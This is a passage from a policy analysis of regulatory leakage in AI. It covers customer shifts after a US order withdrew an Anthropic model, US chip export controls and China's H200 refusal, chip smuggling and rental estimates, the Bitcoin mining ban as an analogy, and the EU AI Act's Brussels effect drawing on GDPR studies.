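The article concludes that Z.ai took Anthropic's customers, but its figures suggest that an attractive new model took share from several companies and would have done so even without the order. MiniMax lost more share than Anthropic after the week of the order, and Tencent and DeepSeek lost nearly as much, though none of these Chinese companies had to withdraw a model. Anthropic's volume fell by about 5% over those two weeks but stayed above its level before Fable 5 came out. The zeros for Z.ai are also doubtful, because the article's daily figures show some use of an older GLM model.

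Few customers had had time to depend on Fable 5, which was on the market for four days. During that time, it received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 on the gateway run by Vercel, which hosts web applications, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Because Opus 4.8 stayed available, many customers could go back to the model they had been using a few days earlier.

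Vercel's data show that GLM-5.2's daily volume on its gateway rose about fifty-fold between 16 June and the end of the month. But Anthropic still received 61% of customers' spending on the gateway in June, down from 65% in May and about the same as in April. Open-weight models accounted for 29% of tokens but under 4% of spending. Their share had been growing since April, mostly because of DeepSeek.

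The shift towards Chinese models also began before the order. Quartz (2026) reports that American companies had sent over 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February. Chinese models had also gained users earlier without an American restriction. Their share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to figures from the research organisation RAND cited by Chen and Soni in Reuters.

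Payments by American businesses don't show many customers leaving either. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, which uses spending records from Ramp's customers, reports that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4%. Only 5.8% of the businesses that spent money on AI paid platforms that offer many companies' models, including Chinese ones, and 93.2% of that group also paid Anthropic. The share of businesses paying Anthropic reached 43.8% in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

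These figures would not show a business that kept paying Anthropic but sent more of its work elsewhere. An analyst quoted by Chen and Soni expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement". In the month after its return, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* attributes this to the model's high price, but fear of another shutdown could also have kept sales low.

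Ramp's figures cover only American businesses, but foreign customers had the strongest reason to leave. Some experts told Chen and Soni that the restrictions had increased worldwide demand for GLM-5.2, but nobody has separated this effect from the model's low price and good results. The order's effects are also hard to measure because Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone. If Americans had kept access, researchers could have compared them with foreign customers, much as Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italians with the French and Austrians.

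Customers who stayed in June may still have changed their plans. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign governments and businesses learned from the shutdown that depending on American AI is itself a risk. If a government now decides to build its own system, the effect may not appear in usage data for years. Eighteen days without a new model is weak evidence of how customers would respond to a permanent ban.

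### Threats to leave and actual departures

Developers can also respond to regulation by leaving. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The Act is now law, and OpenAI still offers its models in the EU. A company has good reason to threaten to leave while lawmakers are still writing a rule, whether or not it intends to go.

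An AI company that moved its headquarters but kept its customers would gain little, because the EU and California rules also cover foreign companies. To escape the rules completely, it would have to leave those markets. OpenAI, Anthropic and Pornhub's Canadian owner all responded to restrictions by changing or withdrawing a service, not by moving their headquarters.

A law can be harder to enforce against a foreign company, though. The Czech owner of XVideos and XNXX kept serving American states, and Brown and colleagues think it relied on the difficulty of taking action against foreign companies. Florida has since sued over the two sites. Laws are easier to enforce against a large AI developer, because it usually has offices, business customers and data centres in the countries where it earns most of its money.

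The developer of Manus, an AI agent created in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, after American officials began examining an American fund's investment in the company. This shows that a young company with few physical assets can relocate quickly. But the pressure to move came from restrictions on investment in Chinese AI, and a safety rule that doesn't limit fundraising gives a company less reason to leave.

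Rules can also affect where staff want to work. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using its newest models, and they waited two weeks for permission to use even Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American developers were born abroad. Many of these people are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the order didn't cover, so the pair overstate its reach when they argue that such a ban shuts out most of those companies' engineers. A lasting ban could still persuade some of the others to take jobs in another country.

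Training is the easiest activity to move unnoticed. A company can rent computers in another country without moving its headquarters or staff, and developers rarely disclose which data centres trained a model. Counts of relocated headquarters would not include this leakage.

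## Controlling chips and data centres instead of software

A company that moves a training run abroad still needs thousands of specialised chips. Some researchers therefore want governments to regulate this processing power, or compute, as well as the models.

### Why compute is easier to control

Sastry and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can detect, withhold and count compute, and that only a few companies supply it.

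A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the AI chips Nvidia introduced in 2022, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, or about as much as 20,000 American homes. Such a site needs building permits and a large grid connection, and it is usually visible in satellite images. But a government could hide one underground at extra cost, and satellite images can't show whether the computers inside are training an AI model or doing something else.

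Unlike a public file of weights, the same processing power can't be used by two developers at once, and whoever holds the chips can disconnect a customer. Officials can also count chips and compare their speeds, while other things a developer needs, such as talented staff, are much harder to measure.

With this information, a government could find out who can train a frontier model. It could also direct compute towards safer projects or cut off developers that break safety rules. But the United States has mainly used its position to hold back Chinese AI. Its chip controls are therefore a good test of whether a few countries can withhold compute, but not of whether doing so makes AI safer.

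### From lithography machines to the cloud

Chip factories use light to print circuits on silicon, a process called lithography. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet light, and the machines that use it took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Manufacturers then package the processor with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor running. Nvidia designs chips but pays other companies to make them. Cloud companies install the finished chips in data centres and rent them to AI developers.

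| Stage | Main suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML (Netherlands) | The only maker |
| Advanced chip factories | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | TSMC had about 90% of the contract market in 2020 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Three companies make most of it |
| AI chip design | Nvidia (United States) | Over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors |
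| Cloud services outside China | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (United States) | Three companies dominate |

The market shares come from Sastry and colleagues and are now several years old.

This concentration lets the United States apply its rules to companies and buyers in countries that never agreed to them. Its "foreign direct product" rule covers chips made abroad with American technology or software. TSMC depends on American tools, so a chip it makes in Taiwan for a customer in a third country may need a US licence. The United States had no comparable power over the hundreds of foreign companies that sold encryption in the 1990s.

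The United States still needs some partners, because one capable supplier that stays outside a control can sell to everyone the others refuse. The suppliers at each stage therefore face something like the weakest-link rule, which is much easier to satisfy with three or four governments than with nearly two hundred.

### The controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States barred Chinese organisations from buying the chips most useful for AI, and restricted the machines and software for making them. The rules did not cover consumer products such as gaming graphics cards. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits, and in October 2023 the US government tightened the limits to cover those too.

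The restrictions on machines depended on the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch government had withheld permission for ASML to sell extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019. But ASML and the Japanese company Nikon also made older machines that use deep ultraviolet light, and other Japanese companies made equipment for later steps in chip-making. In 2023, after talks with Washington, Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment, and the Netherlands did so for the more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. Chinese companies had time to prepare, and Sastry and colleagues cite reports that these companies stockpiled equipment and materials because they expected controls. China responded with its own export controls on raw materials for chips.

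In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with conditions that varied by country group. It also covered some model weights. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally removed most of it in November 2026, including the category for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

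### The H200 and Beijing's refusal

Nvidia's H200 is less advanced than its newest chips but better for training AI than any chip Chinese companies make. The United States had barred its export to China, but after a 2025 summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy it. From January 2026, US officials considered applications one by one. They approved ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff.

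Few chips reached mainland China because Beijing held them back. In April the US commerce secretary told the Senate that China had not yet bought any (Lohn). Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips arrived in August under Chinese import licences that required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company was reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips.

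By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials had reportedly offered to allow limited purchases for training models, but wanted companies to use Chinese chips to run the models.

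Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. The company did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

Beijing's refusal doesn't mean it accepts the American policy. In November a foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and unjustifiably suppressing Chinese institutions, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

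### How much compute each side has

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the United States acquired 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, and 78% of that added in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute, according to a Taiwanese news report on the estimates, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). If both figures for China are right, the average AI chip there is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

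Epoch AI relied mainly on customs records, since companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Its estimates are probably less reliable for smuggled chips and chips made in China.

The Chinese engineer Wu Hequan gives a much narrower gap, with 21% of the world's computing capacity in China and 46% in the United States (Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). These figures cover all computing, not only AI, so they don't contradict Epoch AI's, which are more relevant to frontier training.

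A small share of the world's AI computing capacity can still be a lot of compute. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that this capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, 10% of today's total is about as much as the whole world had just under two years ago. Chinese developers could therefore repeat most of what American developers did with the compute available then, if they could bring enough of their own together.

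In July 2026, China had only three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres in operation or under construction (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Cottier, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*).

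Estimates of Chinese chip production are less certain. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026. Even if it succeeded, its output would only match the number of H200s stored in Hong Kong, and the H200 is more powerful.

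### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

Supporters of the controls can point to the compute gap and to prices. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (over $800,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are still under export control, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that they could legally import, for more than $35 billion. Companies would have had little reason to pay these prices or place these orders if they already had all the compute they wanted.

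But Beijing caused part of this shortage. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would add about a seventh to China's compute, according to a rough calculation from Epoch AI's figures. The largest data centres have the capacity of about 12 million H100s, or 27% of the world's AI compute, so the world total is about 44 million and China's 10% is about 4.4 million. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100. The rest of the gap has several causes. One is that American companies spend far more on data centres, and they would have had more compute than Chinese ones even without controls.

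Critics argue that the controls encouraged China to build a chip industry that American law cannot reach. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor. The processor was in the "7-nanometre" class, a few generations behind the best, and the factory made it without extreme ultraviolet machines. This method is less efficient because the factory has to print the finest layers in several passes. Others reply that China was trying to become self-sufficient long before October 2022, as Sastry and colleagues point out.

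The controls probably did more to create customers for Chinese chips than to start China's effort to make them. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy slower domestic chips with less mature software, but now they may have no choice. Their orders pay for the next generation of chips, just as German subsidies for solar panels paid for better factories. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 have the same effect, so it is hard to separate the two governments' contributions.

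Scarcity has also pushed Chinese developers to get more from each chip. Their methods would save money anywhere, so they might have adopted them without the controls, though probably less urgently. American developers can also adopt the published methods, and one that doubles efficiency in both countries leaves the ratio of compute between them unchanged.

The controls therefore seem to have limited the compute available in China without keeping its developers far behind the frontier. Nobody knows how much of their half-year lag behind American models comes from the controls. The two sides of the debate may be right about different periods, because a control can slow a rival for several years and then lose its effect when the rival's own factories catch up.

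### Smuggled, rented and domestic chips

Because these controls aim to reduce activity abroad, the leakage rate here can mean the share of the withheld compute that Chinese developers replace in other ways. If the controls withhold 100 units of compute and developers obtain 60 from other sources, leakage is 60%. Nobody has estimated the actual rate, but there are some estimates of the amounts involved.

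| Source of compute | Estimate of scale | Main weakness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling through Malaysia | About $3 billion in 2024 and 2025 | Covers one route |
| Renting abroad | $44–62 billion of Nvidia's revenue next year at risk from a new rule | A bank's forecast |
| Chinese chips | Up to 200,000 from Huawei in 2025 | Covers one company and is out of date |

The smuggling estimate comes from a gap in trade records. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over the two years, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap is only suggestive evidence of smuggling. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $3 billion would buy 75,000 chips. That is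 an eighth of the stockpile in Hong Kong, but enough to train a capable model if one developer had them all. Lohn estimates that smuggled chips are worth billions of dollars and argues that stopping even a small fraction of the smuggling would justify more funding for the agency that enforces the controls.

Renting appears to be a much larger source. A Chinese company can use a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore over the internet without importing a chip. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which China isn't allowed to import, but the article doesn't explain what the signs are. Dan Fisher-Owens, a lawyer who specialises in export controls, thinks the training may have taken place in data centres outside China.

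Rented chips give a supplier country more control than smuggled ones, because the owner of the data centre can end the contract. The United States began to use this control on 19 November 2026. A new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, presents the rule as a way to stop companies getting round the limits on physical shipments.

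The threshold is roughly the processing power of 760 H200s, counted across data centres that work together. The government also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. That range gives some idea of the demand the rule affects, but it doesn't measure Chinese rentals. Nvidia may sell the chips to other customers, since its newest products have a backlog of orders. Operators in these countries might also buy from other chipmakers to keep serving Chinese customers. If those chips came from China, the rule would move those customers to compute that Washington can't cut off.

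### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

In 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, which also runs on specialised chips in large halls, and most of it moved abroad within months. Bitcoin is a digital currency, and miners race to add each new block of transactions to its shared record. Their machines make enormous numbers of guesses per second, and the winner receives new bitcoins and fees. The combined speed of all the machines is called the hash rate.

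According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which tracks where miners operate, China's share of the Bitcoin hash rate fell from 44% in May 2021 to zero in July. The global hash rate fell by about half between mid-May and early July and recovered around the end of the year. Between April and August, the American share rose from about 17% to 35% and Kazakhstan's from about 8% to 18%. Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024) report in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* that electricity consumption rose by 7.4% in the nine months after the ban, and that the strain led to several power cuts in Kazakhstan.

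Some miners stayed in China illegally. The Cambridge data show China's share back at about 21% in January 2022, and the earlier figure of zero was probably never accurate, because miners can disguise their location. If the worldwide total was 100 units both before the ban and in January, China's part fell from 44 to 21 and the rest of the world's rose from 56 to 79. The 23-unit fall in China equals the rise elsewhere, so leakage was about 100%.

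This assumes that the total would otherwise have stayed the same, which is doubtful. Bitcoin's price fell by about half between April and July 2021, then reached a record high in November, so it contributed to both the fall in mining and the recovery.

Mining moved so completely because the network pays the same total reward however many machines compete for it. Suppose 100 identical machines share $1,000 a day, so each earns $10 on average. If a ban switches off 44 of them, the other 56 still share $1,000 and earn almost $18 each. The higher income attracts more machines until there are about 100 again. Ibañez and colleagues explain that the hash rate should eventually recover as long as the ban doesn't permanently lower Bitcoin's price.

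Miners could ship their old machines, so the recovery did not have to wait for factories to make new ones. A mining machine typically costs a few thousand dollars and works by itself. It needs cheap electricity, a basic internet connection and few staff, and some miners run theirs in shipping containers away from the grid.

Moving the machines can also worsen the environmental harm. Before the Chinese ban, Sang and colleagues, whose work Ibañez and colleagues discuss, predicted that it would lower global emissions from mining by 0.2% if miners spread across other countries in proportion to existing activity, but raise them by 4.4% if miners went wherever relocation was most profitable. Ibañez and colleagues find that a ban in a country with clean electricity can increase global emissions, which means leakage above 100%.

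AI data centres differ in several of these conditions. An AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), and training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them. An owner who has to leave a country can ship the chips, but not the building, the cooling system or the power supply. Running AI models also has no fixed reward. If some data centres close, the others don't automatically share the same total income, because customers may pay more or use AI less. Competition to build some decisive system first would be closer to mining, since one developer's withdrawal would improve the others' chances.

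These differences would slow relocation but might not prevent it. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so buyers in countries with sites and electricity ready would quickly take any chips that left another country. A country that banned large data centres without controlling where the chips went could therefore see high leakage within a few years.

China banned the use of mining machines but not their sale abroad, so Chinese companies, which made most of the world's supply, could keep exporting them. Controls on chip sales apply at an earlier stage. If the manufacturers had stopped all sales, miners who left China could still have taken their old machines with them, but nobody could have replaced the machines as they wore out, usually within two to five years. A supplier of AI chips can likewise cut off replacements, which a country that only hosts the chips cannot do.

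### Where companies build data centres

Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues (2025) examined whether carbon prices could drive AI data centres out of the EU in *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?*, a study for the German Environment Agency. They distinguish between sending work to an existing data centre abroad, which can happen at once over the internet, and building the next data centre abroad, which takes years. Much AI work could in principle run almost anywhere.

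Even so, Schmid and colleagues expect only moderate leakage, because the AI industry is growing fast and its companies can pass extra costs on to customers. Large technology companies have also announced climate goals that would be harder to meet if they moved to a dirtier grid, and data-protection laws can require companies to keep some data in a particular region. Schmid and colleagues expect more leakage if a future surplus of data centres leaves spare capacity in places with dirty electricity. Leakage also depends on the overall price of energy, of which a carbon price is only one part.

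The study relies on economic theory, interviews and estimates of capacity, and did not measure any relocation. It was completed in December 2024, and companies may be less committed to their climate goals after two more years of rapid building. The point about spare capacity still seems sound for any kind of rule, because work can move immediately only if someone has idle chips.

A modest safety rule resembles a carbon price in this respect. If an audit costs $10 million and a data centre costs several billion, the developer has little reason to choose a worse site to avoid the audit. But if a rule forbids a training run, the developer loses the whole project, and no price increase can cover that loss. It then has a strong reason to train the model somewhere else, even at considerable expense.

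Schmid and colleagues also find that most AI compute is in the United States and China, where climate policy is weaker than in the EU. Both countries have large technology companies and other attractions, so this isn't evidence that carbon prices drove compute there. But it does limit the EU's influence, because a European rule on data centres would cover only a small part of the world's capacity. The EU therefore has more influence through its customers than through the data centres on its territory.

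### Falling compute needs and public weights

Chip controls become less effective against any particular capability as developers find ways to achieve it with less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, the compute needed would fall to one-eighth in two years. A training run that takes 80,000 chips today would then take about 10,000 of the same chips for the same length of time, and fewer if the chips also improved.

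This creates a problem for laws that use compute as a threshold. A 2023 order by President Biden, which Trump has since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the estimated rate, a developer could match such a model two years later with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth of the threshold. The government would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover models of the same ability, and each reduction would subject more universities and small companies to the rule. The threshold works better for identifying developers at the frontier, since they usually use the compute they save to train larger models.

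Developers may also learn to spread training across many smaller sites or use weaker chips, which would make large runs harder to detect. Sastry and colleagues mention this as a threat to the whole approach. If these methods worked, the weaker graphics cards that Chinese companies have ordered by the million would become more useful for training.

Chip controls are least effective once a model's weights are public. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a frontier model may run on a few dozen chips, and developers can often compress a model to run on fewer. A small group of criminals could rent that many chips under a false name, or use Chinese chips, which are better suited to running models than to training them.

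Chip controls can still slow the spread of a public model through an economy or an army, because use on that scale needs large data centres that officials can find. They are most useful against a small group before the model is trained, when a government can prevent a developer from getting enough chips or make access to chips conditional on joining a safety agreement.

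## When one jurisdiction's rules change products elsewhere

The EU has only a small share of the world's AI data centres, but nearly 450 million people live there, and AI companies want them as customers. A company that sells to them has to follow EU rules, and it may find it easier to sell the same product everywhere than to make a separate version for other countries. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect. It is de facto when companies choose to apply EU rules abroad, and de jure when other governments copy the rules.

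Either kind of Brussels effect can produce negative leakage, meaning that a rule in one place also reduces harm elsewhere. German solar subsidies had a similar effect by making panels cheaper for everyone, while the de facto Brussels effect works by changing the product.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford's book *The Brussels Effect* (2020) gives five conditions that make the de facto effect more likely. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applies them to the first draft of the EU's AI Act. The last column of the table shows what has changed since.

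| Condition | Why it matters | The EU and advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Leaving it would cost a company more than complying | At least 15% of the world's AI market, by the 2022 estimate |
| Regulatory capacity | Companies can ignore rules that officials are unable to enforce | Strong legal powers since August 2026, but few staff |
| Strict rules | A rule changes nothing for companies that already meet a stricter one | Stricter than US federal policy |
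| Buyers who cannot leave | Companies cannot avoid the rule by moving the activity | European customers stay in Europe wherever a company trains its models |
| Products that are costly to make in two versions | One version for the whole world is then cheaper | Depends on the rule |

The fourth condition explains why the EU has more influence over products than over investment. Investors can avoid EU rules by moving their money to a country with looser ones, but companies have to follow EU product rules wherever they are based if they want to sell to European customers.

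### One version or two

Siegmann and Anderljung also set out the choice a company faces once it has decided to stay in the EU. In simplified form, it sells the European version everywhere if

A − c > B − d

A is what the company would earn outside the EU from the European version, and c is the extra cost of complying there. B is what it would earn from a version without the EU's requirements, and d is the cost of making and maintaining that second version.

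Suppose B is $1,000 million, A is $980 million and c is $5 million. Selling the European version everywhere then costs the company $25 million, so it will sell only that version if a second one would cost more. If its sales outside Europe were twice as large, complying everywhere would cost about twice as much, and a second version would be worth making even if it cost nearly $50 million. The EU's share of the world market therefore matters as well as its absolute size.

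Software is an ambiguous case because d, the cost of offering different versions, can be very low or very high. A developer can send each country a different version of a program at almost no cost, but first has to create the versions. With AI, the cost of creating them depends on how early in development they diverge. A filter on a chatbot's answers is added at the end, and the developer can switch it on for Europe alone. Training data is chosen near the start, so offering two versions with different data would mean training two models, which for a frontier model would cost far more than $25 million. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking" and expect that rules requiring it will spread the most.

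Training a finished model to refuse certain requests falls in between. It takes much less compute than creating the model, but the developer has to test and update two versions as long as it sells both.

In *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, Josephson used the same five conditions to estimate how likely Californian rules were to spread. Josephson's estimate was about 80% for rules on personal data in training and about 20% for rules that require safety features above a compute threshold. One reason for the low estimate is that a developer could save a copy of a model before its training crossed the threshold, then sell that weaker copy in California and the full model elsewhere.

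### The 2022 forecast and what followed

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring or medical devices. Siegmann and Anderljung forecast how likely companies were to apply each part of the draft Act outside the EU. Most of the dates in the last column come from Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

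| Part of the draft | Forecast of de facto spread | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative systems | Possible, if companies had to redesign recommendation algorithms | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Ban on social scoring | Unlikely, because it mainly affects governments | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Likely | Postponed to August 2028 |
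| Software that hires or manages workers | Plausible | Postponed to December 2027 |
| AI in policing, education and credit | Unlikely, because these markets are regional | Postponed to December 2027 |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Binding, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Notices and labels for chatbots and synthetic media | Likely for some, but weak | Binding since August 2026 |

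Nobody can yet check the most confident forecast, which was about regulated products, because the EU has postponed those rules. The forecast for general-purpose models was more of a guess. It was published three months before ChatGPT came out, when the EU's draft rules had no separate duties for such models, though Siegmann and Anderljung noted that lawmakers might add some. They did, and those duties matter most for frontier AI.

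More than 180 organisations have already signed a voluntary European code on marking AI-generated content, according to Xinhua. OpenAI, one of the signatories, marks its output with two systems, including Google's SynthID watermark. But the signatures are evidence only of what companies promised to do in Europe. Other governments also want labels, and China has required them on some synthetic content since 2023, so a company that labels its output worldwide may not be doing so because of the EU.

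### Websites beyond the reach of EU law

Better measurements exist for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data that took effect on 25 May 2018. It covers organisations in the EU and foreign ones that serve or monitor people there. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Web pages often contact other companies' servers, for example to load advertisements or count visitors, and these third parties may then collect data about the visitor. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. The table shows the immediate change in the number of third-party domains the sites contacted.

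| | Website based in the EU | Website based outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Audience in the EU | −7.6% | −4.5% |
| Audience outside the EU | −4.9% | −2.2% |

The GDPR applies to all of these sites except those based outside the EU whose audiences are also outside it. Even those sites cut their third-party contacts by 2.2%, which is consistent with a de facto Brussels effect. They also cut contacts with domains that set cookies (small files that can identify a returning visitor) by 3.1%, compared with 10.4% for EU sites with EU audiences.

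The effect didn't last at sites the GDPR didn't cover. By November, those sites contacted far more third parties than they had just before the GDPR. Their use of cookies returned to its earlier level by October, then fell again around the time Apple and Firefox released browsers that blocked tracking cookies. Sites the GDPR covered kept their cookie use down.

The GDPR could have affected any website, so Peukert and colleagues had no control group and compared each site with its own earlier trend. They also checked whether Facebook's Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, which broke two months before the GDPR took effect, could explain the change. Contacts with Facebook fell much more after the GDPR than after the scandal.

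Legal uncertainty may explain both the fall and the recovery. In 2018 many foreign website owners could not tell whether they had enough European visitors for the GDPR to apply. Cautious owners might have removed some trackers in May and put them back when they weren't fined. Most of the change came from less popular sites, whereas Bradford's theory is mainly about large multinational companies. If fear of fines was the cause, voluntary compliance with AI rules could fade the same way.

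Other parts of the GDPR have had a more lasting effect abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 study in which 58% of popular websites gave American users both the right to have their data deleted and the right to take it elsewhere. A website that has built the tools to do this for Europeans can offer them to everyone at little extra cost, whereas removing a tracker can reduce its advertising revenue in every country.

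### Apps that left the market

When a rule changes products in other jurisdictions, its harms can spread too. For *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47.2%. Many of the lost new apps would probably have been useful, because the number of new apps reaching 10,000 installations within a year fell by nearly as large a percentage. In the study's economic model, consumers eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps, not counting any gain in privacy.

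These figures cover the worldwide store. If the GDPR was the cause, users in Brazil and India lost apps because of a European law. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

The GDPR was probably not the only cause. Google was clearing old and low-quality apps from its store in 2018, and the number of apps began to fall weeks before the law took effect. Apple's store, which also served European users, had no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policy changes but thought their timing did not match the decline. The survey is good evidence that the law drove some apps away, but the claim that it removed a third of them is much less certain.

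A similar loss among AI companies could help or harm safety. If a costly duty drives out small developers, regulators have fewer companies to watch, but users have less choice and the few large companies that remain gain power. After the GDPR, Google lost less business than other providers of web technology and so increased its market share, according to Peukert and colleagues.

### Which duties follow a model into Europe

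The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. Each provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

Some of these duties are much harder than others to confine to Europe. A copyright policy affects which texts a developer collects before training, so it shapes the model that everyone uses. Once a summary of training data is public, people in any country can read it. If a developer tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the results apply to that model in every market. But the developer could apply the resulting safeguards only in Europe, or withhold the model from Europe and release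 it everywhere else.

Companies can show they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories in August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

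Companies that don't sign the code still have to obey the Act, but must show their compliance another way. The code therefore covers most of the frontier for American hosted models. Its coverage of open-weight models is much weaker. The Act applies to a Chinese company that offers its weights in Europe. The EU could fine that company if it has European revenue, but could not recall weights people had already downloaded.

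Signing the code also doesn't prove that a company changed what it does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their own frameworks for managing severe risks before the code existed. To measure the code's effect, researchers would need to know what these companies would have done without it.

### Products that companies withheld

A company can also keep a product out of Europe. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold write that companies can comply with a rule, evade it or withdraw. They contrast Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C charging ports, which followed an EU requirement, with Apple's and Meta's decisions to delay or withhold new AI products in Europe.

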